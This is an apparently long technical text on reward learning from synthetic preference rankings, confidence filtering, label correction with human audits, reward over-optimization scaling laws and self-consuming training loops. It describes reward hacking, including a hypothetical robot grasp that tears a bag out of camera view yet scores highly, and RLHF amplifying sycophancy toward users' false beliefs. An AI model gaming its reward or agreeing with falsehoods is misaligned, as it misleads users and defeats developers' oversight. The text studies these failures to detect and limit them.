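$$I(U; S) \le I(U; \hat{R}) \le I(U; H)$$

Here $U$ is the user's true reward, $H$ is everything she provided, $\hat{R}$ is the learned reward and $S$ is its rankings of a given set of recordings. $I$ measures how much one quantity reveals about another. No step in the chain can add information about $U$, and each can lose some, so it is unclear why training on synthetic rankings should help at all.

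Synthetic rankings can help a policy because DPO learns only from ranked pairs, and 20 rankings cover very few positions of a bag of chips. With 200 synthetic pairs, the policy trains on what the same reward implies in many more situations. These pairs add no information about the user, but they put the existing information in a form DPO can train on.

That answer doesn't work when a reward trains on its own rankings, because those rankings come from what it has already learned. Any gain then has to come from structure in the unlabeled rollouts. Suppose the user cares only about how far from the edge the gripper holds the bag, and calls a grasp at 1 cm good and one at 9 cm bad. A program that draws the boundary halfway between the nearest good and bad examples puts it at 5 cm. The robot then records many more grasps, all either 0 to 2 cm or 4 to 10 cm from the edge.

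If the program labels every new grasp with its current boundary and refits, the boundary stays at 5 cm, because grasps just short of 5 cm are labeled good and those just past it are labeled bad. If the program instead keeps only labels for grasps more than 1 cm from the boundary, the nearest remaining examples are at 2 cm and 6 cm, so the boundary moves to 4 cm. Repeating the procedure moves it to 3.5 cm, then 3.25 cm, and eventually to 3 cm, the middle of the gap in the robot's behavior.

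This is an improvement only if the user's preference also changes in that gap. If she accepts anything up to 5 cm, the first boundary was right, and selection has made the reward wrong about every grasp between 4 and 5 cm. Unlabeled rollouts can show where behavior divides into kinds, but it is an assumption that her preferences divide in the same place.

The Bradley-Terry loss behaves much like the program in this example. Its gradient with respect to the score gap is $p - q$, where $p$ is the reward's current probability that the first rollout is better and $q$ is the label. If the label is the reward's own probability, the gradient is zero. If the program rounds the label to 1 or 0, training widens the existing gap, so the reward becomes more certain of the same order. *West-of-N* (Pace, Mallinson and colleagues, 2024) tested this with a reward for summaries of Reddit posts. Adding the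 reward's own rankings of random pairs of summaries, with no selection, lowered its accuracy on human rankings from 70.9% to 70.2%.

### Confidence and disagreement

The oldest remedy is a confidence threshold. In *SURF*, the program keeps a synthetic ranking $i \succ j$ only if

$$P(i \succ j) > \tau$$

and adds the loss on the kept pairs to the loss on the human ones. The threshold $\tau$ was 0.99 or 0.999, depending on the task. By the Bradley-Terry formula, a probability of 0.99 requires a gap of 4.6 in total reward. The clips were about 50 steps long and the reward for each step could range from −1 to 1, so an average difference of 0.09 per step was enough. A threshold of 99% is therefore less demanding than it sounds, and nothing guarantees that the reward is right 99% of the time when it outputs 0.99.

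The experiments used simulated robots, and a formula answered every comparison. On a window-opening task, *SURF* needed 400 answers to match a policy trained on the true reward, while the system it builds on needed 2,500. Some of this reduction came from another technique, which crops each clip at random, assuming that a slightly shifted clip deserves the same label. On a walking task, synthetic labels and cropping each helped separately and worked best together. Confidence thresholds of 0.97, 0.99 and 0.999 gave similar results on that task, and 0.95 did worse.

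One network's confidence is weak evidence, since a network can output 0.99 for rollouts unlike anything in its training data. Liu, Li and colleagues (2024), in *LEASE*, therefore fitted three rewards to the same comparisons and looked at how far they disagreed. With $\bar{p}$ the average of their probabilities for the winner and $s$ the standard deviation, the program keeps a pair only if

$$\bar{p} > \kappa_p \quad \text{and} \quad s < \kappa_s$$

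Suppose one pair has probabilities of 0.93, 0.92 and 0.91, which average 0.92 and have a standard deviation of 0.01. A second pair has probabilities of 0.99, 0.97 and 0.80, which have the same average but a standard deviation of about 0.09. With a minimum average of 0.85 and a maximum standard deviation of 0.05, the program would keep the first pair and discard the second.

On three tasks with a simulated robot hand, the synthetic labels were right 85.4% of the time without selection, 86.0% with the confidence rule alone, 85.1% with the disagreement rule alone, and 87.4% with both. Liu and colleagues claim larger gains in the text, up to 6.9%, but their table doesn't support them. If the errors are random, an improvement of two points makes each label about 12% more useful, so discarding more than a tenth of a fixed supply would do more harm than good. But they could easily replace discarded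 pairs because they generated their rollouts with a network that predicts how the robot moves. Replacing pairs from a real arm would require more runs.

The effect on policies depended heavily on the training algorithm. The table gives average scores on six simulated walking and running datasets, where 100 is the score of an expert policy. People provided the labeled comparisons.

| Comparisons used to fit the reward | Conservative Q-learning | Implicit Q-learning |
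|---|---|---|
| 100 human | 59.4 | 65.2 |
| 100 human plus selected synthetic | 64.4 | 66.4 |
| 2,000 human | 64.5 | 77.9 |

With conservative Q-learning, the synthetic labels seem to replace 1,900 human labels, but with implicit Q-learning they close less than a tenth of the gap. The first result is uncertain because one dataset accounts for more than two-thirds of the gain, and that dataset's score had a standard deviation of 18 points across three runs.

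### Several rounds on a language reward model

*Semi-Supervised Reward Modeling via Iterative Self-Training* repeats the cycle of labeling, selecting and refitting on language rewards, with a confidence threshold of 0.8. Each round relabels the whole unlabeled pool, so a pair that falls below the threshold in one round can pass in the next. The test set was RewardBench, which has 2,985 prompts, each with a better and a worse answer. The table gives the percentage of correct choices, averaged over four categories.

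| Starting model | Labeled pairs | Before self-training | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | With every label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, 8 billion parameters | 43,750 | 68.8 | 79.0 | 82.8 | 84.2 | 86.2 |
| Gemma, 2 billion | 175,000 | 52.4 | 55.3 | 62.2 | 62.5 | 65.8 |
| PairRM, 0.4 billion | none added | 58.0 | 68.7 | 69.0 | 70.1 | not tested |

With a sixteenth of the labels, Llama came within two points of the same model trained on all of them. Gains shrank after the first or second round in all three models, as one would expect if the unlabeled answers contain limited structure to exploit.

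The better reward also trained a better policy. The researchers used Gemma's reward before and after self-training to label the same pairs, then trained a small language model with one round of DPO on each set of labels. GPT-4 rated the small model 1.41 out of 10 before DPO, 1.76 after training on the original reward's labels, and 2.29 after training on the self-trained reward's labels. All three scores are poor, but they are in the order we would expect if self-training improved the reward.

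PairRM's average accuracy rose by 12 points, but its accuracy on hard chat questions fell from 53.3% to 43.0%, which is worse than guessing. According to the paper, the benchmark's ordinary chat questions favor models that prefer long answers, while the hard ones favor models that prefer short answers, so a small model improves on one at the expense of the other. PairRM, however, gained only about one point on ordinary chat, far less than it lost on hard chat. Self-training could well produce this pattern by itself, because a reward that prefers long answers labels them as winners, and training on those labels strengthens that preference.

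PairRM's accuracy on safety questions rose from 39.8% to 88.9%. The reason is unclear, because self-training should mostly make a judge more confident in its errors on questions it usually gets wrong. The paper suggests that the unlabeled data filled a gap in PairRM's original training. Perhaps confident, correct labels on other questions also improved its judgments on safety, but self-training is not a reliable way to reverse a judge's errors.

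### The best rollout against the worst

A threshold waits for confident pairs to turn up. Pace and colleagues instead produce them by sampling many answers to the same prompt and pairing the best with the worst:

$$(y_+, y_-) = \arg\max_{y_i,\, y_j} P_\theta(y_i \succ y_j \mid x)$$

where $P_\theta$ is the judge's probability and $y_i$ and $y_j$ range over $N$ answers to prompt $x$. They mostly used $N = 64$.

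Sampling several outputs and pairing the highest-scoring with the lowest-scoring widens the score gap. If errors are random and vary as much as the true rewards do, label accuracy rises from 75% for random pairs to about 95% for pairs made from the highest and lowest of seven scores. But this produces fewer pairs, since seven rollouts from each of ten scenes would give ten pairs instead of 210. This hardly matters for text, but a robot would have to grasp the same bag 64 times to produce one pair like those Pace and colleagues used.

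Pace and colleagues also prove a guarantee. Suppose the judge's probability is always within $\varepsilon$ of the true one, and some pair exists on which everyone would agree. The judge gives that pair a probability of at least $1 - \varepsilon$. The pair it selects gets at least as much, so its true probability is at least $1 - 2\varepsilon$. With $\varepsilon$ = 0.1 and enough samples, at least 80% of the labels are right. But the assumption covers every possible answer, including the strange ones on which learned rewards fail. Searching for the highest and lowest scores tends to find those answers, so the assumption is most likely to fail on the pairs the judge selects. They recognize this danger and report no sign of it up to 64 samples.

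The results for Reddit summaries compare several ways of building the synthetic pairs. The last column tests how useful the reward is for choosing summaries. The summary with the highest reward is chosen from 64 new ones, and a separate model, trained on held-out human rankings, compares it with a single ordinary summary.

| Synthetic pairs added to the human ones | Accuracy on human rankings | Win rate of the reward's pick |
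|---|---|---|
| None | 70.9% | 85.2% |
| Two random summaries | 70.2% | 85.0% |
| Best against a random one | 69.5% | 87.0% |
| Best against worst | 72.5% | 90.4% |

Pace and colleagues found that these gains matched or exceeded those from an equal number of additional human rankings. Doubling the human data usually adds about one point of accuracy, while their synthetic pairs added as much as 2.3. They reasonably attribute this apparent contradiction of the data-processing inequality to which summaries were compared. The human rankings compared summaries that the current policy was unlikely to write, while the synthetic ones compared the policy's own.

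Part of the improvement may also come from turning side-by-side comparisons into separate scores. Their judge compares two summaries, which is more accurate than scoring each one separately, but reinforcement learning needs separate scores. The final reward, which learned from the judge, provides those scores and has the same accuracy as the judge, 72.5%.

### Labels for single answers

Language-model developers have plenty of single answers, written to teach a model how to respond, with no second answer to compare. Lee, Lim and colleagues (2025), in *Semi-Supervised Preference Optimization with Limited Feedback*, label these by whether the reward exceeds a threshold $\delta$. The program looks at the rewards of known winners and losers and chooses the threshold with the lowest estimated error:

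$$\text{error}(\delta) = P(\text{win})\,P(r < \delta \mid \text{win}) + P(\text{lose})\,P(r > \delta \mid \text{lose})$$

The reward is the average log-probability that the policy gives to each word or part of a word in the answer. If winners and losers are equally common and their rewards follow normal distributions with the same standard deviation, the best threshold is halfway between the two averages. With that threshold, 31% of the labels are wrong when the averages are one standard deviation apart, and about 7% are wrong when they are three apart. Training starts with only the ranked pairs and gradually shifts toward the single answers as the rewards of winners and losers move apart.

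Lee and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, some threshold separates every known winner from every known loser with high probability. The conditions are severe, since a 95% guarantee for 611 pairs requires averages about nine standard deviations apart. A single threshold also may not suit all prompts, because ranked pairs train the reward only to compare answers to the same prompt. A mediocre answer to an easy question might get a higher average probability than an excellent answer to a hard one.

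Still, the results were good for a Mistral model with 7 billion parameters. With 611 ranked pairs and 20,786 single answers, it won 26.7% of comparisons on a standard test, after an adjustment for length. The best alternative reached 18.2% with the same pairs and 19.1% with ten times as many. Llama 3 scored 14.8% with 611 pairs, against 14.9% for the best alternative, and took the lead only with ten times as many pairs, by 20.7% to 16.7%.

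It is unclear how much of this reflects human preferences. As Pace and colleagues note, GPT-4 supplied the ratings in the dataset the pairs came from, and a version of GPT-4 also judged the test. In Lee and colleagues' example of a question about sewing on a button, the policy seems to have picked up numbered steps and a list of materials from a single similar answer. That is a real benefit, but the policy might get it by imitating good answers, without any labels.

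One of their smaller experiments raises a similar doubt. The model had to learn that the shortest of ten words beats the longest. With ten pairs, half of them deliberately reversed, the labels contained no net evidence for either direction. The method still reached 75.7% accuracy, and did worse with more such pairs. Lee and colleagues present this as robustness to noise, but the accuracy most likely came from a preference for short words that the model already had or that it found in the unlabeled words. If the user had preferred long words, the same preference would presumably have lowered accuracy.

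### What selection gives up

All these rules rely on the judge's own scores, so they catch only errors that come with small gaps or with disagreement. If glare from a lamp greatly lowers the reward for every edge grasp, the judge will score the middle squeeze much higher, and the pair will pass any threshold. Sampling the best and worst rollouts would make this more likely, by pairing a middle squeeze in good light with an edge grasp in full glare. Comparing three rewards doesn't help much if all three learned from the same 100 comparisons, because they will probably agree on the wrong answer where those comparisons were misleading.

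A reward also learns less from pairs it already ranks confidently. If it gives the winner a probability of 0.99, the pair's weight in the gradient is only a fiftieth that of an undecided pair. This matters less for DPO, where the weight depends on the policy's implied rewards, which start out equal. The policy can therefore still learn from a pair that the reward ranks easily. Still, if every kept pair compares a clean grasp with a dropped bag, the policy will learn not to drop bags but will learn little about where to hold them.

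Human rankings don't gain from the same treatment. Earlier work on summaries found that removing the less certain human rankings made a reward worse, whereas Pace and colleagues improved one by removing the less certain synthetic pairs. They suggest this is because discarded synthetic pairs are easy to replace, and because a person's ranking of a close pair is still evidence about what people prefer. A synthetic ranking of a close pair mostly repeats the judge's estimate of where the boundary lies.

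Using conservative Q-learning, Liu and colleagues tested how the confidence threshold affects the policy by raising it from 0.85 to 0.95 and leaving the disagreement threshold at 0.05. The policy's score fell from 78.4 to 70.6 on a walking task but rose from 127.0 to 130.6 on a task of turning a pen in a robot hand. They explain that a stricter rule makes the labels cleaner but narrows the range of behavior they cover, and that the hand tasks have simpler rewards, so a stricter rule can work there. Since no threshold is a safe default, a developer has to try several and test the resulting policies, which requires a trusted way to grade them.

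A reward's accuracy on human rankings isn't a reliable guide to choosing synthetic pairs. In the table of Reddit results, pairing the best summary with a random one gave the least accurate reward, but it still led to better picks than training without synthetic pairs. When Pace and colleagues repeated their method on answers from a newly trained policy, the reward also became less accurate on old human rankings but better at choosing among the policy's current answers. Discarding pairs that the policy was unlikely to write improved accuracy less than discarding uncertain pairs, but led to better picks.

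### Correcting the labels with human ones

Selection can't remove a mistake that the judge makes confidently. Removing such a mistake requires new information about the user, which a small number of human labels can supply if the program uses them to measure the judge's error.

Suppose a developer wants to know how often the user prefers a slow grasp, A, to a fast one, B. The judge prefers A in 70% of 200 new pairs. On another 20 pairs, which the user has also labeled, the judge prefers A 14 times and the user 11 times. The judge therefore seems to overstate her preference by 3 in 20, or 15 percentage points. The corrected estimate is

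$$0.70 + (0.55 - 0.70) = 0.55$$

This is the same 55% that the 20 human labels give alone, because the judge happened to favor A equally often in both sets. The benefit is in the precision. From the human labels alone, the standard error is $\sqrt{0.55 \times 0.45 / 20}$, or about 0.11. For the corrected estimate, the program adds the variance of the 200 synthetic labels to the variance of the measured error. If the judge and the user disagreed on just three of the 20 pairs, the standard error is

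$$\sqrt{\frac{0.70 \times 0.30}{200} + \frac{0.1275}{20}} \approx 0.09$$

where 0.1275 is the variance of the differences between the user's labels and the judge's.

Without the judge, it would take about 33 human labels to reach the same precision, so the 200 synthetic labels add as much precision as about 13 human ones. An unlimited number would add only as much as about 19, because the uncertainty about the judge's error would remain. If the judge agreed with the user less often, the corrected estimate could be less precise than one that ignored the judge. For example, if they disagreed on seven pairs, five in one direction and two in the other, the totals would still be 14 and 11 and the estimate still 55%, but its standard error would be 0.13.

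As in an audit, the 20 pairs must not be among those used to fit the reward. If the fitted reward reproduced the user's 20 answers, the measured error would be zero and the estimate would stay at 70%, however wrong the reward was on new pairs. Labels from an audit can also be used for the correction if the audited pairs are a random sample of the pairs used for training. If the developer keeps only confident synthetic pairs, the human-labeled pairs must pass the same filter.

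Pham, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *DeDPO*, apply this correction to the DPO loss when training models that turn text into images. Let $\ell(i, z)$ be the loss on pair $i$ with label $z$. With $N$ pairs in total, of which people have labeled $n$, the corrected loss is

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{\text{all pairs}} \ell(i, \hat{z}_i) + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{\text{human-labeled}} \left[\ell(i, z_i) - \ell(i, \hat{z}_i)\right]$$

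where $\hat{z}_i$ is the synthetic label and $z_i$ the human one. The first term is ordinary training on synthetic labels. The second measures how much the loss changes when human labels replace them. On average, the two terms containing $\hat{z}_i$ cancel, so the expected loss is the one that human labels on every pair would give. This holds however bad the judge is, though a bad judge makes the loss noisier.

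Pham and colleagues rewrite the formula as a single loss with altered labels. An unlabeled pair keeps its synthetic label, while a human-labeled pair gets

$$\hat{z}_i + \frac{N}{n}\left(z_i - \hat{z}_i\right)$$

Having very few human labels makes the method fragile as well as imprecise. With 20 human labels among 220 pairs, $N/n$ is 11. If the judge and the person agree that A is better, the label stays at 1. If the judge's label is 1 and the person's is 0, the corrected label is 1 − 11 = −10. That is large enough to offset similar mistakes on about ten unlabeled pairs, provided the model treats similar pairs similarly, as Pham and colleagues assume. A model flexible enough to memorize that one pair could keep lowering its loss without limit and leave the judge's other mistakes in place.

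They consider two sources of synthetic labels. The first is a general vision-language model not trained on preferences, and its labels stay fixed during training. The second is the image model itself, which ranks the two images by its implied DPO rewards, and here the program ignores pairs whose implied preference probability is close to 0.5. Their theory requires the judge and the policy to be trained on separate data, so the second source meets this requirement only if the developer sets some human labels aside.

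Pham and colleagues report that the corrected loss works with both sources, and that the resulting image models match and occasionally outperform ones trained on human labels for every pair. Matching them would be a strong result, but it is a little odd that some models do better, since the corrected loss has the same target as the fully labeled one. The improvement might be due to chance, or to synthetic labels being less noisy than individual people's. Nobody seems to have tried the method on a robot, where the pool of pairs would be thousands of times smaller.

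### Where human rankings are thin

Correction needs human labels on the kinds of rollouts that the judge gets wrong. If none of the 20 labeled pairs includes a grasp under the lamp, the measured error says nothing about the lamp. In such regions, a developer can use pessimistic labeling, which ranks rollouts by a lower bound on their reward instead of the best estimate:

$$R_{\text{low}} = \hat{R} - k\,u$$

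Here $u$ is the uncertainty of the score, and $k$ sets how cautious the labels are. We might get $u$ from the spread among several rewards, or from the rollout's distance to the nearest rollout the user has ranked.

Suppose a familiar edge grasp scores −0.20 with an uncertainty of 0.05, and an unusual corner grasp scores −0.10 with an uncertainty of 0.20. The ordinary ranking puts the corner grasp first. With $k$ = 1, the lower bounds are −0.25 for the edge grasp and −0.30 for the corner grasp, so the edge grasp ranks first. The rule in *LEASE* would probably discard this pair, whereas pessimistic labeling keeps it, which steers the policy back toward behavior the user has seen. Many methods that train policies on recorded data are similarly cautious. According to Liu and colleagues, these methods either keep the policy close to the recorded behavior or lower their estimates for unfamiliar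 actions.

This caution deliberately introduces a systematic error. If the user would have liked the corner grasp better, the labels teach the policy to avoid it, and the policy then produces fewer such grasps for her to rank. The method also depends on an accurate measure of uncertainty. If glare causes the same scoring error in all three rewards, they will agree, $u$ will be small, and the lower bound will be as wrong as the score. Distance from the ranked rollouts is a safer measure in that case, but only if the glare produces features far from those in the ranked rollouts. When an unusual grasp keeps scoring well, showing it to the user is better than continuing to mark it down.

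## Repeated training against a fixed learned reward

A developer can use the same learned reward for as many rounds as robot time allows, each time ranking new rollouts from the latest policy. The reward never changes, so a wrong label can't make it worse. But the process is still a feedback loop, because each policy update changes which rollouts the reward scores next. If the reward overrates some behavior, the policy produces more of it, even if the user never ranked an example of it.

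Suppose a robot squeezes the middle of the bag in 79% of its grasps, holds the edge in 20%, and in the remaining 1% uses a corner grasp that tears the back of the bag, where the camera can't see. The true rewards for these grasps are 0, 1 and −1, but the learned rewards are 0, 1 and 2, because the corner grasp looks like an exceptionally clean edge grasp on camera. Each round of training multiplies every grasp's share by $\exp(r)$, where $r$ is its learned reward, and then rescales the shares to add up to 100%. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences* (Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues, 2024) derives this rule for a model that imitates the winners of comparisons among many candidates.

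| Rounds | Middle squeeze | Edge grasp | Tearing grasp | Average learned reward | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 79% | 20% | 1% | 0.22 | 0.19 |
| 1 | 56% | 39% | 5% | 0.49 | 0.33 |
| 2 | 28% | 53% | 19% | 0.91 | 0.33 |
| 3 | 9% | 45% | 46% | 1.37 | 0.00 |
| 5 | 0% | 12% | 88% | 1.88 | −0.76 |

The first round of training helps, so a developer who stopped there would have no reason to doubt the learned reward. By the third round, the gain has disappeared, although the learned reward has risen in every round, a pattern called *over-optimization*. Auditing a random sample of 50 starting rollouts before training would probably have missed the cause, since there is a 61% chance that such a sample contains no tearing grasp.

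Capping the reward doesn't prevent this, because the rule depends only on differences between scores. RAPL's reward can't exceed zero, but subtracting 2 from every learned reward in the example would put the tearing grasp at zero and leave the shares unchanged.

### Measuring over-optimization

Measuring how far a policy can be optimized before its true reward falls requires the true reward of thousands of outputs. Human judgments are expensive to collect at that scale, so Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, replaced them with the scores of a language reward model with 6 billion parameters, which they called the gold reward. They labeled 100,000 pairs of answers by always preferring the one with the higher gold reward, and used 90% of these labels to train smaller reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimized against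 a smaller model's reward and tracked the gold reward.

They did this with best-of-$n$ sampling and with reinforcement learning. Best-of-$n$ sampling generates $n$ answers from the policy and returns the one with the highest learned reward. It leaves the policy unchanged, whereas reinforcement learning updates it.

They measured the distance from the starting policy by the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which RLHF also uses as a penalty. It is the logarithm of the ratio of an output's probability under the new policy to its probability under the starting one, averaged over the new policy's outputs. In the chip example, the KL divergence is 0.15 after one round and 3.9 after five. For best-of-$n$ sampling, it is $\log n - (n-1)/n$, or about 0.6 for four answers and 5.9 for 1,000.

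With $d = \sqrt{\mathrm{KL}}$, Gao and colleagues found that two formulas fit the gain in gold reward:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d)$$

$$R_{\mathrm{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

$\alpha$ sets how fast the gold reward rises at first, and $\beta$ sets how strongly over-optimization pulls it down. (This $\beta$ is unrelated to the one in DPO.) Each method has its own pair of values. In the first formula, the peak is at $d = \alpha/2\beta$. If $\alpha$ were 1 and $\beta$ were 0.25, the gold reward would peak at a gain of 1 when the KL divergence reached 4, which takes about 150 answers per prompt. At a divergence of 16, the gain would fall to zero. Halving $\beta$ would move the peak to a divergence of 16 and double its height.

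Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-$n$ formula using data for up to 1,000 answers, then found that it predicted the results well for up to 60,000. The formula for reinforcement learning is less satisfactory near the start, where it implies an infinitely steep rise.

Independent, normally distributed error in the learned reward can't explain the decline. Selecting for a high score selects partly for this error, and when the error varies as much as the true reward, only half of any gain in score is real, but the true reward still rises with the score. A decline requires another kind of error, such as very large errors on rare outputs like the tearing grasp.

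Larger learned rewards gave higher gold scores. In reinforcement learning, the same $\alpha$ fitted rewards of every size, and only $\beta$ changed with size. More comparisons also helped, though less regularly, and below about 2,000 comparisons the rewards were hardly better than chance. Using four times as much data improved the gold score substantially, but going over the same data four times made no difference. RAPL uses far fewer rankings, but a reward that is useful in one round may not be safe over many.

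Policies with 1.2 and 6 billion parameters reached their highest gold reward at almost the same KL divergence, so the larger policy didn't over-optimize faster. It gained less from training because it started out better.

The set-up may understate how serious the problem would be if real people judged the outputs. The gold reward and the rewards fitted to it were all built on the GPT-3 family of language models, so they could share errors that a person wouldn't make. A policy that exploited a shared error would raise both scores, and the curve would show an improvement.

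### Later results for direct methods and for data

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues, 2024) was the first paper to extend the curves to methods like DPO, which have no separate reward to exploit. It still found the same rise and fall for DPO and two relatives, IPO and SLiC. According to *Mitigating Reward Over-optimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms with Importance Sampling* (2025), the decline appeared at every model size, often more clearly in smaller models.

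The 2025 paper also reports that generating new answers during training gives a better trade-off between KL divergence and performance than using a fixed dataset, but doesn't prevent the eventual decline. Developers repeat training with fresh rollouts because of this advantage. *KL Penalty Control via Perturbation for Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) describes a rise and then fall in performance as common to direct methods, and a 2026 survey, *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, finds the pattern consistent across training methods and model sizes.

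The most substantial revision concerns the amount of data. Gao and colleagues had found no clean formula for it. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. For $M$ comparisons and a KL divergence of at most $K$, they prove that the gain in true reward can't exceed

$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1 + 2pM)\}}$$

where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the true reward and $p$ is the share of all possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt. The bound has two parts. A policy that stays close to its starting point can't gain much, however good its reward is. And if the comparisons cover only so many answers, the most anyone can do is find the best of those, which improves very slowly as their number grows.

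With $p = 1$, the gain is at most 3.1 standard deviations with 60 comparisons and 3.8 with 600. The suitable KL budget also grows slowly, by about 30% when the comparisons increase from 1,000 to 10,000. A developer who trains twice as far because the dataset has doubled is therefore likely to train too far. Synthetic rankings from the same reward don't count toward $M$.

The proof assumes that the true reward of each answer is independent of the others, so comparing two answers gives no information about a third. A reward built on features works only because such comparisons do give information about other answers. The bound therefore can't be applied directly to RAPL, and the experiments matter more than the proof.

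Aouad and colleagues used a gold reward with 70 billion parameters and fitted rewards with 0.6 to 4 billion. They increased the number of comparisons, $M$, from 600 to 300,000 and recorded the highest gold reward that best-of-$n$ sampling reached with up to 8,192 answers. For the smallest fitted reward, a curve in $\sqrt{\log M}$ explained 99.2% of the variation in this maximum, compared with 80.3% for $\sqrt{M}$ and 57.1% for $M$.

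The evidence for very slow growth is strong, but the exact formula is less certain. A curve in $\log M$ explained 99.0% of the variation, and it fitted slightly better than $\sqrt{\log M}$ when the smallest reward learned from noisy labels. For the two larger rewards with clean labels, $\sqrt{\log M}$ fitted significantly better. Each prompt contributed 300 comparisons, and the datasets ranged from two prompts to 1,000, so part of the gain may come from the variety of prompts rather than the number of comparisons. Aouad and colleagues didn't train a policy or use human preferences, and they list both as future work.

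All these curves come from language models. Tien and colleagues' spinning arm in Reacher shows that a simulated robot can also earn a high learned reward while failing at its task. But comparing finished policies doesn't show when the true reward began to fall, or whether either formula would fit. Tian and colleagues' results can't show this either, because they trained for a single round on the real arm.

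### Losing one of two good behaviors

Over-optimization lowers the true reward, which a developer can detect by asking the user to grade some rollouts. Repeated selection can also remove behavior without lowering the true reward, which makes the loss harder to detect.

Ferbach and colleagues had image generators in mind. A service shows a user several images, the user picks one, and the picked images become training data for the next version. In their model, the generator produces $K$ candidates, and candidate $x_k$ wins with probability

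$$\frac{e^{r(x_k)}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{r(x_j)}}$$

which is the Bradley-Terry formula for more than two candidates. The next version learns to produce exactly the distribution of winners. When $K$ is large, the sum in the denominator is close to $K$ times the average of $e^r$, so an output's chance of winning depends only on its own reward. This gives

$$p_{\text{next}}(x) = p(x)\,\frac{e^{r(x)}}{\mathbb{E}_p\left[e^{r}\right]}$$

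After $t$ rounds, the policy is proportional to $p_0(x)e^{t\,r(x)}$, where $p_0$ is the starting policy. This is also the solution to the RLHF objective with a KL penalty of $\beta = 1/t$. Ten rounds of selecting preferred samples and training on them therefore have the same effect as RLHF with a penalty of 0.1, even though the process isn't explicitly set up to maximize a reward.

In a hypothetical example, a user is indifferent between grasping the left edge of the bag, A, and the right edge, B, but the learned reward favors A by 0.5 because of an accident of lighting in the original videos. The policy starts with equal shares of A and B. With many candidates, each round multiplies the odds of A over B by $e^{0.5}$, or about 1.65. The table gives A's share for this case and for two others, in which the policy imitates the winners of pairs.

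| Rounds | Many candidates | Pairs, winner drawn by the formula | Pairs, higher score always wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 62% | 56% | 75% |
| 2 | 73% | 62% | 94% |
| 5 | 92% | 78% | over 99.9% |
| 10 | 99% | 93% | over 99.9% |

In the first case, 20 rollouts after one round would contain about 12 left-edge grasps instead of 10, a difference that could easily be chance. After ten rounds, grasp B would be nearly gone. The user's grades would not change, because she likes both grasps equally. She would discover the loss when a bag stood with its left edge against a wall, blocking the left-edge grasp.

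Comparing fewer candidates slows the process down. The last column is the most worrying for synthetic rankings, because the response with the higher learned reward usually wins every time. The size of the gap between scores then has no effect, so a gap of 0.01 would remove B as fast as a gap of 0.5. Keeping the best of eight candidates would raise A's share to 99.6% in a single round. The numbers would differ for DPO because it doesn't simply imitate winners, but it trains on the same one-sided labels.

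Ferbach and colleagues prove a general version of this result. In each round, the average of $e^r$ rises by at least

$$\frac{K-1}{K}\cdot\frac{\mathrm{Var}\left[e^{r}\right]}{e^{r_*}}$$

where $r_*$ is the highest reward that the starting policy can reach. Improvement therefore depends on variation among the outputs, and selection uses that variation up. In the limit, the average reaches its maximum, the variance falls to zero, and only outputs with the top score remain. If several kinds of output tie for that score, their relative shares stay as they were at the start. A tie is a lot to ask of a neural network's scores, though, so in practice even a user's favorite behaviors will rarely survive together.

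They illustrated this with a generator of small images from CIFAR-10, a dataset with ten classes such as airplanes and cats. In each of ten rounds, they generated 50,000 images, selected 2,500 and retrained the generator on them. When the reward was a classifier's probability that an image showed an airplane, the generator eventually produced almost only airplanes. When the reward was the classifier's confidence in whatever class it chose, it was meant to favor no class, but the classifier was more confident about some classes than others, and the classes' shares of the images became steadily more unequal.

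Mixing real images into every round largely prevented this. With one selected synthetic image for every two real ones, the class shares stayed roughly equal, while the average reward still rose before leveling off. The theory guarantees a bounded KL divergence from the real data, but only when synthetic outputs make up less than $1/K$ of the training data, where $K$ is the number of candidates per choice. With eight candidates, the limit would be an eighth. The image experiment stayed stable with a third of its data synthetic, so this condition is probably stricter than necessary.

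### When a bias in the labels grows in the policy

The title of Ferbach and colleagues' paper promises that selection optimizes human preferences, and it does if people make every selection according to their true reward. If a learned reward makes the selections, the loop optimizes the learned reward. The effect on anything else follows from the same update. For any measurable property $g$ of a rollout, such as its true reward,

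$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{next}}[g] - \mathbb{E}_p[g] = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}_p\left(g,\ e^{r}\right)}{\mathbb{E}_p\left[e^{r}\right]}$$

The covariance is positive when rollouts with more of the property tend to have higher $e^r$. The exponential gives extra weight to rollouts with the highest learned rewards. The covariance is an average over the current policy, so it can change sign during training. In the chip example, the covariance between the true reward and $e^r$ was positive at the start. After one round, when tearing grasps made up 5% of the rollouts, it was already slightly negative.

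Wei and Zhang (2025), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data*, studied a mixture in which some selections follow the true reward and others follow a different one. If the exponentials of the two rewards have a positive covariance, the expected true reward still rises. If the covariance is negative, the increase is no longer guaranteed, and the true reward may fluctuate without reaching its maximum. Adding real data doesn't restore the guarantee, because it holds the policy near its starting point while the wrong selections keep pushing in the same direction.

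Sycophancy, in which a language model agrees with a user's false belief instead of correcting it, is a well-documented case of such a push. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) apply the covariance formula with $g$ equal to 1 when an answer agrees and 0 when it corrects. By this formula, weak optimization increases sycophancy if agreeing answers have a higher average reward than correcting ones. Under strong optimization, a few agreeing answers with extreme rewards can reverse the result.

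They trace the difference in rewards back to the people who labeled the data. Each pair of an agreeing and a correcting answer has some log-odds that people choose the agreeing one. If the Bradley-Terry model fits people's choices, the learned reward favors agreement exactly when the average of these log-odds is positive. The average can be negative even if people choose the agreeing answer most of the time. For example, if they chose it 60% of the time in nine pairs but only 1% of the time in a tenth, where it endorsed an outrageous falsehood, the average would be slightly negative because the strong preference in the tenth pair outweighs the mild preferences in the other nine.

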